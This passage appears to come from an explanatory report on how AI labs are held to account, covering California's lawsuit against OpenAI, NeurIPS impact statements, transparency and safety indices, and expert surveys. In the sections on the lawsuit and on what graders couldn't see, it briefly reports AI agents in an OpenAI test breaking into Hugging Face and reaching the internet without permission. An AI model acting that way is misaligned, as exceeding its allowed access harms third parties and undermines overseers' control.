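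The US federal government has relied mostly on companies' promises. Under the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping that commitment. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose a friendly auditor, or none, would face embarrassment but no fine. Federal officials can still act when they want to, as they did by restricting Fable 5, which no evaluator could have done.

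#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack under law much older and more general than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and that he calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. He also argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

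If the court accepts the argument about deception, a lab's statements about its safeguards could bind it even where no AI law applies. The lab would have to keep its promises or stop making them, and if labs chose to say less, outsiders would know less about their safeguards.

The fines may be trivial. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that counted each of the 80 incidents once would impose at most $200,000, though it could instead count the number of people OpenAI misled, for example. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes as risky, and he is asking a judge to order the company to change them. Such an order could make OpenAI stop a test it wants to continue, which none of its assessors can do.

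## Surveys and audits of what labs do

METR's evaluators can read many of Anthropic's internal records. Almost everyone else who judges a lab has to rely on what the lab publishes and what its staff will tell them. Audits and surveys based on this material are fairly good evidence of what labs disclose, but much weaker evidence of how labs behave.

### Statements of risk

Since 2020, researchers applying to certain Stanford University grant programmes for AI research have had to describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reviews the statement with them, and the programme releases no money until the review is finished. The review covers harms beyond those considered by an institutional review board, the committee that protects people who take part in studies.

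*Ethics and Society Review* evaluates the panel's first year, in which it handled 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, gaps in the data, and dual use (the chance that others will turn useful research to harm). Of the researchers who responded to the evaluation, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project (95% interval 37% to 77%; the width implies only about 26 responses). All respondents were willing to submit future projects.

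This is some evidence that the review changed research, because the discussion came before the work and most respondents noticed an effect. But it rests on their own reports, which can be as unreliable as the programmers' estimates in METR's trial. All the respondents were willing to continue, but this is weak evidence because refusing would mean going without the money. A stronger test would compare research plans before and after the review, or apply the review to a random half of the grants. There are now enough proposals to try this. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) counted more than 160, worth over $67 million.

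In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analysed the statements from all 1,898 papers. About 10% of papers opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable", and the average statement was 169 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

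Broader impact statements used words meaning "positive" an average of 4.6 times each, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure because an author can imply a benefit without using these words. In a closer reading of 300 statements, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) found that 24% mentioned bias, 19% mentioned privacy, and only 6% mentioned effects on labour.

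None of this shows that any research changed. Most authors had probably finished the work before they wrote the statement, and studying the text can't reveal experiments that researchers decided not to run. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which almost half of authors finished their statement within an hour and very few spent two hours or more. Of those surveyed, 16% sought outside help, which is the nearest thing to evidence of changed behaviour.

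NeurIPS dropped the separate broader impact statement after a year. Authors instead filled in a checklist that asked, among other things, whether they had discussed negative effects, and any such discussion now took up space in the paper itself. Ashurst and colleagues think one year was too short to judge what such statements could achieve. The conference also set no standard of quality, so even a careless paragraph met the requirement. At Stanford, a panel could ask researchers for more before they received their funding. A company could do the same by withholding computing time instead of money.

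### An index of transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main model. It has 100 indicators worth one point each, covering the data and computing used to build the model, the model itself and its release, and its use afterwards. Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents.

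Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points, so a score partly reflects the effort a company puts into answering. For the six companies without reports, an AI agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it missed information that the team had found on eight.

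The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the latest score isn't directly comparable with those. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had deliberately made several harder to satisfy. The list of companies also changed, and only half as many sent in reports as the year before. Some of the decline in transparency is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its 2025 one.

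Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Outsiders would need to know about use and its effects to judge whether a release did any good. The average company earned 13.8 of 30 points for disclosure about the model and its release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

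### How a lab earns a point

One indicator gives a company a point for disclosing the stages of a model's release. Suppose Larch's developer states on a public page that its own staff used the model from March, forty security firms from May and the public from July. Two scorers read the page and award the point.

A company can earn this point without being any safer. A rival could rush through the same stages in three days without looking for harm at any of them, publish a similar page and earn the point. A lab that spent a year on a careful staged release but told nobody would not earn it. The disclosure still has some value, because customers and journalists can see that the rival allowed one day per stage and ask why.

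Other points have even less to do with safety. If a developer rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy the training used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that knows. A company also gains a point for publishing its model's weights, after which it can no longer withdraw the model. A few indicators do depend on conduct. To earn the bug bounty point, for instance, a company has to run a public programme that rewards people for finding faults.

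Wan and colleagues also chose to weight every item equally, so disclosing the water used in training counts for as much as disclosing the thresholds at which a company considers a model dangerous. This isn't a flaw in their index, because they set out to measure transparency, but the index would make a poor ranking of safety.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a questionnaire, which five answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the domains they knew best.

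Eight of the nine companies are also in the transparency index:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Safety index, 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Middle group | C | D+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | Middle group | C | D |
| Meta | Middle group | D+ | F |
| Alibaba (Alibaba Cloud in the safety index) | Middle group | D− | F |
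| xAI | Bottom group | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Middle group | F | F |
| Mistral | Bottom group | F | F |

The weakest domain across the industry was existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

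The experts decided how much each indicator mattered within a domain, and the institute gave the six domains equal weight. If existential safety counted for half the total, Anthropic's grade would fall from C+ to about C, though the company would still come first. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Small gaps, such as the Chinese company Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud, therefore mean little.

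Two of the indicators measure companies' relations with campaigners more than their conduct. One is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could do well on both without changing how it tests or releases a model.

#### Why DeepSeek's results differ

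DeepSeek is in the same group as Anthropic and OpenAI in the transparency index but second from last in the safety index, mainly because the two indices use different criteria. In the transparency index, DeepSeek gets credit for publishing its weights. In the safety index, it is marked down heavily for having no published safety framework and no clear whistleblowing policy, and it got an F in four of the six domains.

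Even in the safety index's information-sharing domain, DeepSeek got only a D−. That domain covers topics such as voluntary international commitments, incident reporting and positions on regulation, but not training data or computing. The dates also differ, since Wan and colleagues assessed DeepSeek's May 2025 flagship model.

Differences in national practice may also explain part of the gap. American companies tend to publish their own safety policies, while Chinese companies often point to government rules. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, but they still rated deference to the government as a poor strategy for extreme risks. That is a reasonable judgement about planning, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's current models do more harm than those of rivals graded C.

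#### What the graders couldn't see

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the July edition because it ran broad tests and used outside testers. That same month, agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face. In late May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but this was not public.

The graders had no access to OpenAI's internal alerts, and the institute says it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful. The institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards, which was close to the right advice. But the graders gave the top grade for risk assessment to a company that was failing to act on its own warnings. Graders for this kind of index can detect a missing policy much more easily than a policy that staff don't follow.

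### Promises to the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well their public behaviour matched these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for model weight security was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

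A company that scores zero because it discloses nothing about how it protects its weights may still have good security. It may keep the details private partly because they could help a thief. The Future of Life Institute left the protection of weights out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. Neither assessment can show the public whether the weights are safe. An independent inspector could examine the security and publish only a verdict, which would inform the public without helping thieves.

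The study is still a useful test of the promises. If nobody outside a company can tell whether it has kept a commitment, the commitment gives the public little protection. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies show how they meet their commitments, and that future commitments be specific enough to check.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed opinions on what labs should do, rather than what they were doing. It invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements in the survey. About 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and carry out red teaming.

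The leading labs now do most of these things in some form. Another statement was that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Four companies have since weakened promises of this kind. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with the statement, and each could imagine a different threshold for "sufficiently" dangerous.

The 98% also describes only the people who answered. If everyone who didn't respond had disagreed, support among those invited would have been about 54%. That is very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule it out. The organisers had also chosen whom to invite. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critical review of large surveys in AI research, found misleading practices and warned that survey results can shape public narratives and be used to justify a direction for AI development. In a policy debate, people could easily misquote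 "98% of respondents" as "98% of experts".

### What researchers expect labs to keep for themselves

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Eleven of them worked or had worked at frontier companies. Krueger was also one of the seven experts who graded companies for the safety index. One question was whether labs would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

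Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six gave more nuanced answers. According to the paper's summary, 17 of 25 participants held the broader expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use.

Participants gave several reasons for keeping a model secret. In 12 interviews they mentioned that a public model could help competitors, and in ten that a company's limited computing power might be more valuable for its own research than for serving customers. Six raised the danger of the capability spreading. Against secrecy, ten mentioned the need for revenue and investment, and seven thought a government might stop a company from keeping such a model to itself.

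Even from a random sample, ten out of 20 would be a loose estimate, with a 95% interval of 27% to 73%. This sample was far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. They found some by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts and recommendations, which probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously. Claude sorted the answers into categories, which could have introduced further errors. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many researchers hold each view.

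Events since then have given both sides some support. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily with no plan to release it, but Anthropic and OpenAI also began selling Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. One participant described a middle path, in which a lab keeps its strongest model internal and sells cheaper ones distilled from it. Such a lab could publish a full system card for every product and score well on many indicators, even though its strongest model never appeared in an index.
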